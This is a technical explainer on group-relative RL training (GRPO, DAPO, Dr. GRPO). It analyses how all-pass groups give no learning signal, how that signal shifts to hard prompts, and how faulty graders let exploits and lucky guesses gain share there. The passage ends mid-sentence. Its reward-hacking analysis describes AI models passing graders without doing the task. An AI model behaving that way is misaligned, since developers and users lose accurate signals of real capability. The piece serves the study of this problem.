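# Vanishing learning signal when every sampled response in a group gets full reward

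## How group-relative training turns rewards into learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks that a computer program can mark, such as maths problems and coding jobs. The model writes a solution, and the program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. An optimiser then adjusts the model to make responses that passed more likely. Developers use the method on models that have already learned to predict text. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, credit it with improving models' reasoning in mathematics and coding, provided the program reliably recognises a correct answer.

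Many versions of this training sample a group of responses to one task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. When every response gets full reward, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the task, even though answering it took as much computing as any other. Researchers have tried dropping such groups, replacing them, and finding other uses for them. One safety concern is that if easy tasks stop contributing, the model may learn mostly from hard ones, and when it cannot find the real solution to a hard task, it may still find a flaw in the grading program.

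The *grader* is the program that marks responses (many papers call it the verifier). A *prompt* is one training task, and its *pass rate*, p, is the probability that a single response from the current model gets full reward.

### From reward to advantage

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Training changes those probabilities. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, a response is sampled and the probability of its tokens is raised in proportion to the reward. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) reports that raw rewards fluctuate widely, which makes the updates noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, ideally the model's expected reward on that prompt.

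A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. A passing response has a small advantage if the model nearly always passes the prompt, and a large one if it nearly always fails. Training lowers the probability of responses with a negative advantage.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for this stage of training, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gave two reasons for removing that network. It is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. It also has to predict a value at every token, although the reward usually arrives only at the last one, which makes it hard to train accurately. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the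 baseline.

### One GRPO step

With a pass/fail grader, a single step goes like this:

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and samples G responses to each from the current model. The G responses to one prompt form a *group*.
2. The grader gives each response a reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread around the mean.
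5. The optimiser applies each response's advantage to every token in that response and updates the model. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can push any token's probability.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to one formula:

advantage of response i = (reward of response i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose G is 8 and four responses pass. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. Each pass gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failure gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. For any number of passes k, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, a form that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use to compare several training methods. It gives these values for a group of eight:

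| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

In an *all-pass group*, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every difference is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and dividing by it would leave the advantage undefined. Trainers avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, so the advantage is exactly 0. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives this version of the formula. The advantages in an *all-fail group* are also 0. Under pass/fail grading, GRPO gets a reward signal only from a *mixed group*, which has at least one pass and one failure.

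In GRPO's original form, the update from an all-pass group is not exactly zero. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* includes a penalty that pulls the model back towards a reference copy of itself, and this penalty applies even when reward contributes nothing to the update. *DeepSeekMath* also scored responses with a trained reward model, and eight responses will seldom tie exactly when scores fall on a continuous scale.

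Ties became routine with pass/fail grading. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that grades responses with a simple check of the final answer. The stated reason is that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. The system scores failures as −1 instead of 0, which leaves the advantages in the table unchanged. It also drops the penalty term, so an all-pass group contributes nothing.

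Groups whose advantages are all zero also weaken the learning signal from the rest of the batch, because the optimiser averages over all the groups it has collected. According to *DAPO*, this shrinks the overall update and makes it more sensitive to noise.

### Dropping a group, replacing it, or trying the prompt again

The best-known response to the problem is *dynamic sampling*, which *DAPO* introduced in March 2025. Its published algorithm runs as follows:

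1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample G responses to each prompt from the current model.
3. Grade them.
4. Discard every group in which all responses passed or all failed, and put the mixed groups in a buffer.
5. If the buffer holds less than the target amount, go back and draw another batch of prompts. The model does not change in the meantime.
6. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

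The experiments in that paper used batches of 512 prompts with 16 responses each. The number of responses the trainer must generate to fill a batch varies from step to step, so a practical version needs a stopping rule. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training software, sets a maximum number of batches, ten in its example. If the buffer is still short after that, the program stops with an error, and the guide suggests changing the settings or reconsidering how hard the data are. Any mixed groups beyond the target go unused.

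*Zero-variance filtering* leaves all-pass and all-fail groups out of the update but, unlike dynamic sampling, does not replace them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) adopted this rule and distinguishes it from dynamic sampling. If 212 of the 512 prompts in a batch produce mixed groups, plain GRPO averages over all 512, including 300 groups of zeros. Filtering averages over only the 212, while dynamic sampling draws new prompts until it has 512 mixed groups. Since the 300 dropped groups contributed nothing to the sum, filtering changes only the denominator, so the same information produces a larger step.

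Under either rule, a prompt whose group the trainer discards can come up again on the next pass through the data, and may then produce a mixed group. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* treats permanent removal as a separate technique, in which the trainer drops a prompt from later passes once its recorded pass rate reaches 0.9.

A trainer can also keep sampling the same prompt until the results differ, as in the method of Xiong and colleagues. In each round, the trainer samples more responses to every unresolved prompt. In the balanced variant, it stops sampling a prompt once it has collected enough passes and enough failures, or once it has reached the sampling limit. It then cuts the pool of responses down to a small group with both kinds of result where possible. The main experiments allowed up to 32 responses per prompt and trained on 4 of them.

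An all-pass group does not prove that the model has mastered the prompt. At a pass rate of 0.9, eight responses all pass 43% of the time, but 32 responses all pass only about 3% of the time, so sampling more responses will usually produce a failure to learn from.

Some later papers describe dynamic sampling in words that suggest further attempts at the same prompt. Xu and Ding write that it "continues generating responses until non-zero advantages are achieved", and *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a paper on training models to judge image quality, says that it "dynamically resamples low-variance groups". The algorithm in *DAPO* instead drops the prompt and moves on to others.

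The mix-up matters for understanding where the learning signal comes from. If the trainer draws prompts at random, plain GRPO, zero-variance filtering and dynamic sampling all learn from the same blend of easier and harder mixed groups at any given moment. Dynamic sampling collects more of them per update. Sampling the same prompt again changes the blend, because it turns groups that would have been all-pass or all-fail into mixed ones. Xiong and colleagues object that dynamic sampling confines training to a narrow band of middling difficulty. That is a fair comparison with their own method, but plain GRPO is just as narrow, because the groups that dynamic sampling discards would have contributed nothing.

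### Reward hacking

A grader checks only what its designers wrote into it. Moya and colleagues cite a harmless case from inductive reasoning tasks, where the model receives labelled examples and has to state the general rule behind the labels. The grader tests only whether the response labels each of those examples correctly. Models trained on such tasks often skip the rule and list the labels instead, and the grader passes them.

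*Reward hacking* here means getting reward from the grader without doing the task as intended. It does not require intent, so a program that happens to pass an incomplete set of tests but fails on other inputs counts too. Moya and colleagues call any wrong response that the grader accepts a hack, and they define the *hacked share* as the probability that an accepted response is a hack. This separates a model's pass rate from whether its passing responses are correct.

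Other authors use the term "reward hacking" differently. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) applies it to training as a whole, when measured reward rises while performance on the true objective falls. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, follows the looser custom of using it for any cheating on a task. A footnote adds that a model under test receives no reward for its score, so cheating during a test is only evidence of what the model learned in training.

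GRPO gives a hack that passes the same advantage as an honest solution that passes. If four responses in a group of eight pass and one of them is a hack, the hack gets an advantage of +1, as do the three honest ones. If all eight pass by hacking, every advantage is 0, and the reward neither reinforces hacking nor discourages it.

### The argument in four steps

The safety worry about hard prompts depends on a chain of four claims.

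1. **All-pass groups give no signal.** For GRPO with a pass/fail grader, this follows directly from the advantage formula.

2. **Their number grows as the model improves.** On a fixed set of prompts this is what one would expect, and *DAPO* reports such a rise during training. Algebra does not guarantee it, though, because a developer can keep adding harder prompts.

3. **The remaining signal comes increasingly from hard prompts.** "Hard" has to mean hard for the current model and still passable. A prompt on which every response fails gives no more signal than one on which every response passes, so the signal cannot simply move to the most difficult tasks in the set.

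4. **On those prompts, a larger share of the rewarded responses are hacks.** The intuition is that honest solutions become rare on hard prompts, while a hole in the grader may be as easy to use as before. Suppose that one response in a hundred is a successful hack on every prompt. Where ninety in a hundred solve the task honestly, hacks make up about 1% of the passes. Where only one in a hundred does, they make up half. And if a hack is the only pass in a group of eight, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. The assumption doing the work is that the hacking rate stays level as tasks get harder, and that is a matter for measurement.

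## Mathematical analysis: where the signal goes when easy prompts fall silent

One can check much of the first three claims on paper. The advantage formula gives zero whenever all the rewards in a group are equal, whether every response gets full marks, half marks or nothing. Bay and Yearick call any such group *silent*.

The trainer draws the G responses separately from one fixed model, so the chance that all of them pass is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. For G = 8 it rises from 43% at a pass rate of 0.9 to 66% at 0.95 and 92% at 0.99. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G by the same reasoning, which leaves

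chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Under the formula, a prompt that the model passes 1% of the time gives no learning signal exactly as often as one it passes 99% of the time. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) finds that, for groups of eight, a prompt is more likely than not to give no signal when its pass rate is below 0.083. By symmetry, the same is true above 0.917. Doubling the group size G to 16 only halves the lower threshold, to 0.042.

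In the formula, p is the pass rate on a single prompt, so using a dataset's average pass rate underestimates the share of silent groups whenever prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose a model always passes half the prompts and always fails the other half. The average pass rate is 0.5, for which the formula gives under 1% silent groups, but every group is silent. Aphale and Liu use one model's average pass rate of 0.02 and get 85% silent groups, which is better read as a lower bound.

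Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, raise the related worry that a first success may be rarer than the formula implies, because responses to one prompt tend to fail in similar ways. This seems mistaken for separate draws from one model, since a shared way of failing shows up as a low p. Bay and Yearick checked the formula on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with 64 recorded attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. When they used each problem's own pass rate, the formula came within about a percentage point of the silent share they got by drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts.

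### How hard a mixed group pushes

Bay and Yearick also proved how strongly a mixed group moves the model. For each response i, let sᵢ be the change to the model's parameters that raises the probability of that response fastest (in calculus terms, the gradient of its log-probability). GRPO's update for one prompt is the average of advantage × sᵢ over the group. With k passes out of G, the proof runs:

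1. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G.
2. Each pass therefore has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ), and each failure has −k/(Gσ).
3. Write s₊ for the average of sᵢ over the passes and s₋ for the average over the failures. The k passes add k(G − k)/(Gσ) × s₊ to the sum, and the G − k failures subtract k(G − k)/(Gσ) × s₋.
4. Dividing the sum by G gives k(G − k)/(G²σ) × (s₊ − s₋).
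5. But k(G − k)/G² is just σ², and σ²/σ = σ.

So the update is σ × (s₊ − s₋), where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which GRPO divides by. The factor (s₊ − s₋) points away from the failures and towards the passes.

Bay and Yearick describe σ as exactly the size of the update. This is true in their simplified model, where each prompt has a single parameter and s₊ − s₋ equals 1. In a real language model, the length of s₊ − s₋ varies from prompt to prompt, and we can't tell from the algebra whether it tends to be longer on hard prompts. The identity also leaves out the clipping rule and any penalty term. Within these limits, σ measures how much of the update comes from the pattern of rewards.

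The table sets this number beside the advantages for groups of eight. Its last two columns show what happens without the division by σ.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass / a failure (GRPO) | Multiplier on s₊ − s₋ (GRPO) | Advantage of a pass / a failure (no division) | Multiplier on s₊ − s₋ (no division) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0.33 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1 / −1 | 0.50 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.25 |
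| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0.33 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 / none present | 0 | 0 / none present | 0 |

When one response passes and seven fail, the passing response gets an advantage of +2.65, a strong signal for that response. The group's overall signal is still only two-thirds that of an evenly split group (0.33 against 0.50), because only one response contributes to the positive side. A group with seven passes has the same overall signal as a group with one, so this measure favors neither easy nor hard prompts.

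### What dropping the division changes

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed removing the division by σ and called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). They argued that dividing by a group's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Without the division, the multiplier becomes σ², as shown in the last column. A group with one pass then has 44% of the multiplier of an even split, compared with 66% under GRPO. Groups whose responses all get the same reward give no learning signal under either rule.

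When one response in a group of eight gets a different reward from the other seven, the group's advantages average about 0.66 in size, against 1 for an even split. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes "difficulty bias" as very easy and very hard prompts getting larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the one odd response. GRPO overweights very easy and very hard prompts only in comparison with Dr. GRPO.

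*DisCO* (2025) points out that Dr. GRPO still weights prompts by p(1 − p), and calls this a difficulty bias too. The two criticisms judge bias by different standards. Dr. GRPO maximizes the average pass rate itself, and the p(1 − p) weight appears because a pass rate near 0 or 1 changes slowly. In the limit of large groups, GRPO instead maximizes 2 arcsin √p, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. On that scale, a gain of one percentage point in pass rate counts equally at p = 0.05 and p = 0.95, and more than twice as much at either as at p = 0.5.

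On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that, for very large groups, the division raises the share of the total update going to prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because so many groups at the extremes gave no learning signal. The simulation used 6,000 artificial prompts with one parameter each, so progress on one could not help with another. After 150 steps, GRPO had brought the quarter of prompts that started out hardest to an average pass rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. The division therefore helps hard prompts, although it favours easy ones by the same rule.

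Liu and colleagues' training comparison cannot show how much this matters in a language model, because Dr. GRPO removes a second division, by response length, at the same time. That division had been softening the penalty on long wrong answers, and the main effect they report is that wrong answers became shorter.

### What still acts on a silent group

The KL term, which penalizes the model for moving away from its reference copy, can still affect training when every response in a group gets full reward. In Zhou and colleagues' formula for a single token, a zero advantage leaves a push of −β(1 − u), where β sets the strength of the penalty and u is the token's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability under the current model. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Then u is 0.67 and the push is −0.33β, back down towards 0.6. When all the responses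 pass, the KL term may therefore slightly reverse the training that made them pass.

Some trainers also add an entropy term, which rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out so it keeps trying different answers. This term doesn't depend on the grader's scores either. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open reasoning models, warns that the KL and entropy terms gain relative weight as silent groups multiply and can make training unstable. The models' developers therefore dropped silent groups from each batch, and they also left out the KL term. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run that kept the KL term, where it was the only term guiding the model in 59% of training steps.

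### A worked pool of prompts

An example shows where the signal goes as a model improves. Suppose 60% of the prompts in a pool are easy (p = 0.98), 20% are middling (p = 0.5) and 20% are hard (p = 0.05), and the model samples eight responses per prompt. Later in training, it passes the easy and middling prompts 99% of the time, while the hard ones remain at p = 0.05. The table shows how many mixed groups to expect from 1,000 randomly drawn prompts.

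| Class | Prompts drawn | Early pass rate | Early mixed groups | Later pass rate | Later mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 0.98 | 90 | 0.99 | 46 |
| Middling | 200 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.99 | 15 |
| Hard | 200 | 0.05 | 67 | 0.05 | 67 |
| All | 1,000 | | 355 | | 129 |

Hard prompts supply about 19% of the mixed groups at first and about 52% later, so the third claim in the safety argument can come true. But they yield 67 mixed groups both times. Their share grows only because the model has mastered the other prompts, and the total signal has shrunk by almost two-thirds.

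The easy prompts matter less than you would expect from the argument. If they stopped producing mixed groups while the middling prompts stayed at 0.5, the hard prompts' share of mixed groups would rise only from 19% to 25%. Most of the shift comes from the middling prompts, which supplied more than half of the mixed groups at the start.

Counting groups ignores how strongly each one affects the update. When each mixed group is weighted by σ, as in GRPO, the hard prompts' share goes from 16% to 53%. Dr. GRPO calls for the average of σ² instead, which Aphale and Liu show is p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G. The share then goes from 13% to 55%, so the choice between the two methods barely affects the outcome.

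The result depends much more on how hard the hard prompts are:

| Pass rate of the hard prompts | Their share of mixed groups, early | Their share, later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

When hard prompts have a pass rate of 0.01 and mastered prompts have a pass rate of 0.99, both kinds produce mixed groups equally often, so hard prompts make up 20% of the mixed groups, the same as their share of the pool. Below 0.01, hard prompts are under-represented even after everything else has been mastered. At a pass rate of p = 0, they never produce a mixed group at any group size. Zhou and colleagues call hard prompts "discovery-limited" because, when p is small, the chance of seeing even one pass in a group of G responses is only about G × p.

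The learning signal therefore shifts to prompts that the model passes occasionally, but more often than it fails the prompts it has mastered. The example also holds the pass rate on hard prompts fixed at 0.05. If training raises that rate too, these prompts produce more mixed groups for a while, but they also become easier.

### Dynamic sampling and the mix of prompts

Because dynamic sampling fills the batch with mixed groups, it might seem to speed up this shift. At any given moment it does not, and a short calculation shows why. Let m be a prompt's chance of producing a mixed group and v its average update when it does. A silent group contributes zero, so plain GRPO's expected update is the average of m × v over all prompts. Dynamic sampling looks only at mixed groups, and a prompt turns up among those in proportion to its m. Its expected update is the same average divided by M, the share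 of all groups that are mixed:

expected update with dynamic sampling = expected update of plain GRPO / M

Dividing by M stretches the update without turning it. In the worked pool the stretch is 2.8 times early on, when 35.5% of groups are mixed, and 7.7 times later. Hard, middling and easy prompts all get the same factor. In a batch of 512, plain GRPO has about 34 mixed groups from hard prompts at both stages. Dynamic sampling has 97 early and 267 later, but it has scaled up the others to match, and a higher learning rate would have had the same average effect. (Adam, a common optimiser that rescales updates by their recent size, cancels part of the stretch anyway.)

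A lemma in *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), a paper on training models to use software tools, shows that deleting responses with zero advantage leaves the expected update unchanged, provided the trainer still divides by the original number of responses. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) instead excludes groups whose responses all get the same reward from both the sum and the count used to compute the average, as zero-variance filtering does.

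The calculation assumes that the trainer draws prompts uniformly, weights every group equally and uses no KL or entropy term. It also compares the two methods on the same model. Over a whole run, larger and steadier updates may bring the model to the later stage of the worked example in fewer steps, and the hard prompts' share would then rise sooner.

Permanently removing easy prompts, however, changes the direction of the update, because their contribution drops out of the sum. The Skywork developers used such a rule alongside their batch filter. At the start of each training stage, they discarded every prompt that the model had answered correctly every time in the previous stage. If such a rule removes the whole easy class, hard prompts make up half of all draws instead of a fifth, and 25% of mixed groups instead of 19%. Once the rule has also removed the middling prompts, every mixed group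 comes from a hard prompt, whereas uniform sampling would have given 52%. Removing prompts above a 90% pass rate also shifts training toward hard prompts. Removing prompts that always fail would not reverse this shift, since they were contributing nothing to the update.

If the trainer instead keeps sampling each prompt until it has at least one pass and one failure, every prompt supplies exactly one mixed group, however easy or hard it is. The hard share then stays at 20% throughout, as long as no pass rate reaches 0 or 1. Xu and Ding, who treat dynamic sampling as retrying, calculate that this takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses per prompt, which is 3 at p = 0.5, 20 at 0.05 and 100 at 0.99. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, a version of dynamic sampling improved performance on the hardest prompts fastest, but it too appears to redraw the same prompts, so its result does not apply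 to the original method.

### A theorem about penalties on hard prompts

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that dynamic sampling amplifies penalties more than rewards on hard prompts. They infer that the model learns to avoid its wrong answers when it should build on its rare correct ones. This conclusion seems to conflict with the analysis above.

The proof is short. Take one prompt and one response that passed. Its group is silent only if the other G − 1 responses passed too, which has probability p^(G−1), and in that case its advantage is zero. Removing those zeros raises the average advantage of a passing response by a factor

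α⁺ = 1 / (1 − p^(G−1))

The same reasoning for a failing response gives

α⁻ = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1))

On a hard prompt, the first factor, α⁺, is close to 1 because a passing response is almost never in a group where every response passes. The second factor, α⁻, is large. At p = 0.1 with groups of eight, α⁺ is 1.00 and α⁻ is 1.92, so the average penalty nearly doubles while the average reward barely changes. At p = 0.05, α⁻ is 3.3. Larger groups shrink the gap between the factors, and above p = 0.5, α⁺ is the larger of the two.

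The theorem is correct, but the inference from it is doubtful because the factors are averages per surviving response and do not account for how many responses survive. For example, 1,000 groups of eight on a prompt with p = 0.05 contain about 7,600 failures, of which about 2,290 are in mixed groups. Filtering makes the average penalty per failure 3.3 times larger but leaves 3.3 times fewer failures, so the total penalty does not change. Advantages also add up to zero within every mixed group, so rewards and penalties balance, and refilling the batch scales both by 1/M.

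The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Gan and colleagues fix a single prompt and the outcome of a single response, and ask how large that response's advantage is if its group survives. The calculation about direction fixes only the model and how the trainer draws prompts, and sums over all responses. Only this second result bears on where training pressure goes.

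*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar conditional quantity, the average advantage within mixed groups. Hard prompts look easier than they are in these groups, because a group needs at least one pass to be mixed. At p = 0.05 with groups of eight, the average pass rate within mixed groups is 0.149, and this inflated baseline makes the average advantage too low. On easy prompts, the baseline is too low and the average advantage too high. Yang and colleagues state that the error averages to zero when silent groups are included, so this result gives no reason to expect a tilt in the total either.

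Both teams propose giving hard prompts more weight. Gan and colleagues double the advantage of correct responses in any group where fewer than half passed. Adding this to DAPO raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 34.6% to 39.6% for one model and from 41.5% to 46.9% for a larger one. This is decent evidence that extra weight on rare successes helps, but it does not show that dynamic sampling had caused a shortfall, because Gan and colleagues did not try the doubling with plain GRPO. Unlike dynamic sampling, the doubling deliberately shifts training towards hard prompts.

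### Ties under graded rewards

Using a finer scale than pass/fail makes ties rarer but doesn't eliminate them. If the reward for a coding task is the fraction of tests passed, eight complete solutions all score 1.0 and the group still provides no learning signal. The same happens with any capped reward once every response in the group reaches the maximum. Responses can also tie below the maximum. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trains a model to answer medical questions, scoring each criterion as correct, missing or wrong and then averaging the scores. Exact ties were common enough that the method uses a separate signal to break them.

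A tie may be too easy to break. Suppose all eight responses are correct and one earns an extra 0.001 for being brief. The mean is 1.000125 and the standard deviation is about 0.00033. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the brief response an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each, the same as for one correct answer and seven incorrect ones. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the general rule: when the main reward is tied, even a very small extra term produces advantages of ordinary size, unless that term is also tied or is so small that the constant added to the denominator outweighs it. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, would give the brief response only +0.000875.

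When the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns only from the extra term. *EFRame* (2025) warns that a length term may reward the shortest answer when every response is wrong and penalize the longer ones when every response is right. It recommends pass/fail rewards where possible. *LightningRL* (2026), which adds a reward for generating text quickly, describes the same problem in groups with no correct answer, where only speed separates the responses and the model often learns to game the speed reward. In *MGE-PO* (2026), the extra term depends on the model's uncertainty, and a wrong response can get a positive advantage.

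DAPO's reward also has such a term, a penalty for overlong answers. In Gan and colleagues' description, the filter checks only correctness, so it discards an all-pass group even when the length penalty has made the rewards unequal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines a more deliberate way to break the tie by adding invented failures to the group. Adding one invented zero to eight real passes gives each pass an advantage of about +0.33, and adding more zeros increases it.

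Partial credit also changes the pool in the worked example. Eight incomplete attempts at a hard task may pass different numbers of tests, which gives the group a signal even though nobody solved the task. Eight complete solutions to an easy task still tie at full reward. If every group from a hard prompt has unequal scores and the other classes behave as before, hard prompts make up 41% of the groups with a signal early on and 76% later, compared with 19% and 52% under pass/fail grading. Even prompts with no chance of a full solution would contribute a signal. A graded reward can therefore shift training towards hard prompts more strongly than dynamic sampling does.

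## Mathematical analysis: what a faulty grader teaches on hard prompts

The calculations so far assumed that every response the grader passed was a success. Real graders make mistakes, and the fourth claim in the safety argument is that some of those mistakes matter most on hard prompts.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

A grader can accept a bad response or reject a good one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that which error is more common depends mainly on what the grader checks and who built it. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On maths problems, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of the correct ones, often because of notation or formatting. Test suites for code mostly err by accepting incorrect code, because a handful of tests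 can't cover every input.

Wrong rejections make honest passes rarer, though they don't reward hacks. They may be most common on hard problems, where honest passes are already scarce. In one study in the survey, a grader without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws a second distinction, between random and systematic errors, which matters more for training. A random error occurs by chance, so the same wrong response may pass once and fail the next time. A systematic error depends on the prompt and the response, so the same flaw passes every time and the model can learn to produce it.

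### Random errors mostly slow learning down

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how random grading errors affect GRPO. Suppose the grader accepts a correct response with probability a and an incorrect one with probability b.

1. A correct response then has an expected reward of a, and an incorrect one b.
2. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both and divides both by the same standard deviation σ.
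3. In large groups, the average advantage of correct responses therefore exceeds that of incorrect ones by (a − b)/σ.

If a is larger than b, the model moves towards correct responses. If b is larger, it moves towards incorrect ones, and if they are equal, it moves in neither direction. In training runs on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, models switched from learning to unlearning at the predicted point. In theory, training with a grader for which a − b = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one but reaches the same final accuracy.

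Even with random grading errors, training on hard prompts still moves in the right direction on average, as long as the model sometimes solves them. Suppose the model solves a prompt 1% of the time and the grader randomly accepts 1% of wrong responses. About half of the accepted responses are then wrong. But a wrong response is accepted only 1% of the time, compared with about 2% for all responses, so its average advantage is negative.

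If the model never solves the prompt, every response has the same expected reward. By chance, about 7.7% of groups of eight still contain both rewarded and unrewarded responses. Dynamic sampling keeps these groups, and each one pushes the model in an arbitrary direction.

An exploit is different because the grader accepts it every time, as it does a correct solution. The average b obscures this because it also includes the wrong responses that the grader rejects. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adjusts advantages for random errors, but Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has tested that correction against an error the model can exploit.

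### The hacked share of passes

Let q be the chance that one response passes honestly and h the chance that it passes by an exploit, so the pass rate p is q + h. Then

hacked share of passes = h / (q + h)

In the table, h stays at 1% while the prompt gets harder. The last column gives the average advantage of a hack in a group of eight, accounting for how many of the other seven responses pass.

| Honest pass rate q | Hacked share of passes | Average advantage of a hack |
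|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | +0.91 |
| 0.02 | 33% | +2.46 |
| 0.001 | 91% | +2.58 |

The hacked share rises further when the grader also rejects honest solutions. If it rejected 49% of those in the middle row, q would fall to about 0.01 and the hacked share would rise from 33% to 50%.

The last column is high on hard prompts because a hack there is usually the only pass in its group, and a lone pass gets a large weight. An honest lone pass gets the same weight, so the weighting does not favour hacks within a prompt. But it makes each hack on a hard prompt count almost three times as much as a hack on a prompt that the model passes half the time.

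Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, make nearly the same split, with lucky guesses in place of exploits. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. If a model reasons its way to the answer only 2% of the time and otherwise guesses, over 90% of its passes come from guessing. The effect depends on the type of answer. In a set of about 7,400 maths problems, they put the chance of a lucky guess at 4.8% for whole numbers between −10 and 10 and at zero for algebraic expressions.

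The proposed remedy gives every pass the same advantage, however rare it is, and scales the penalties on failures to balance the passes. By the formula, a group with one pass in eight gets a seventh of the weight of a group with seven passes. The method therefore shifts training towards easier prompts, and it does not distinguish a guess from a solution. It raised a small model's average on eight maths benchmarks to 36.6%, from 34.2% under GRPO. But DAPO reached 36.3% while keeping the large weight on rare passes.

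### Whether the exploit or the honest solution wins

The hacked share describes one moment in training and may later grow or shrink. Gupta and Joshi say the field most lacks a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative training. Moya and colleagues supply part of that theory. They assume a fixed set of prompts and a pass/fail grader that never changes and never rejects a correct response. They also assume that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in infinitely small steps, with no sampling noise and no division by σ.

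Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible responses: an honest solution, an exploit and a failure. Each has one adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training raises the honest solution's score at the rate q(1 − p) and the exploit's at the rate h(1 − p). The logarithm of h/q therefore changes at the rate

(1 − p)(h − q)

Whichever kind of pass is more common gains on the other. Following the equations until the grader accepts 99% of responses gives these results, again starting from h = 1%:

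| Honest pass rate at the start | Hacked share at the start | Hacked share at 99% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 33% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 99.9% |

So in this model, difficulty not only raises the initial share but also determines the outcome, which changes once honest passes become rarer than hacks. GRPO's division by σ would change how fast training follows this path but not the path itself, at least for one prompt and large groups.

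Rad and colleagues similarly find that when a prompt has several correct methods, the one that starts out most likely eventually displaces the rest. In their equations, a dependable exploit behaves like one more accepted method, so it can displace honest solutions even if they are more common overall at the start. For example, if an honest pass rate of 0.02 is spread evenly over four methods, each has a rate of only 0.005, and a single exploit at 0.01 eventually displaces them all.

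These results depend on giving each response its own score. Rad and colleagues also analyse an update with a KL penalty on each step. Under that update, the probability of every accepted response grows by the same percentage, so the hacked share of accepted responses would never change.

A language model uses the same parameters for every response, and for this case Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition. The hacked share grows when the sum of two terms is positive:

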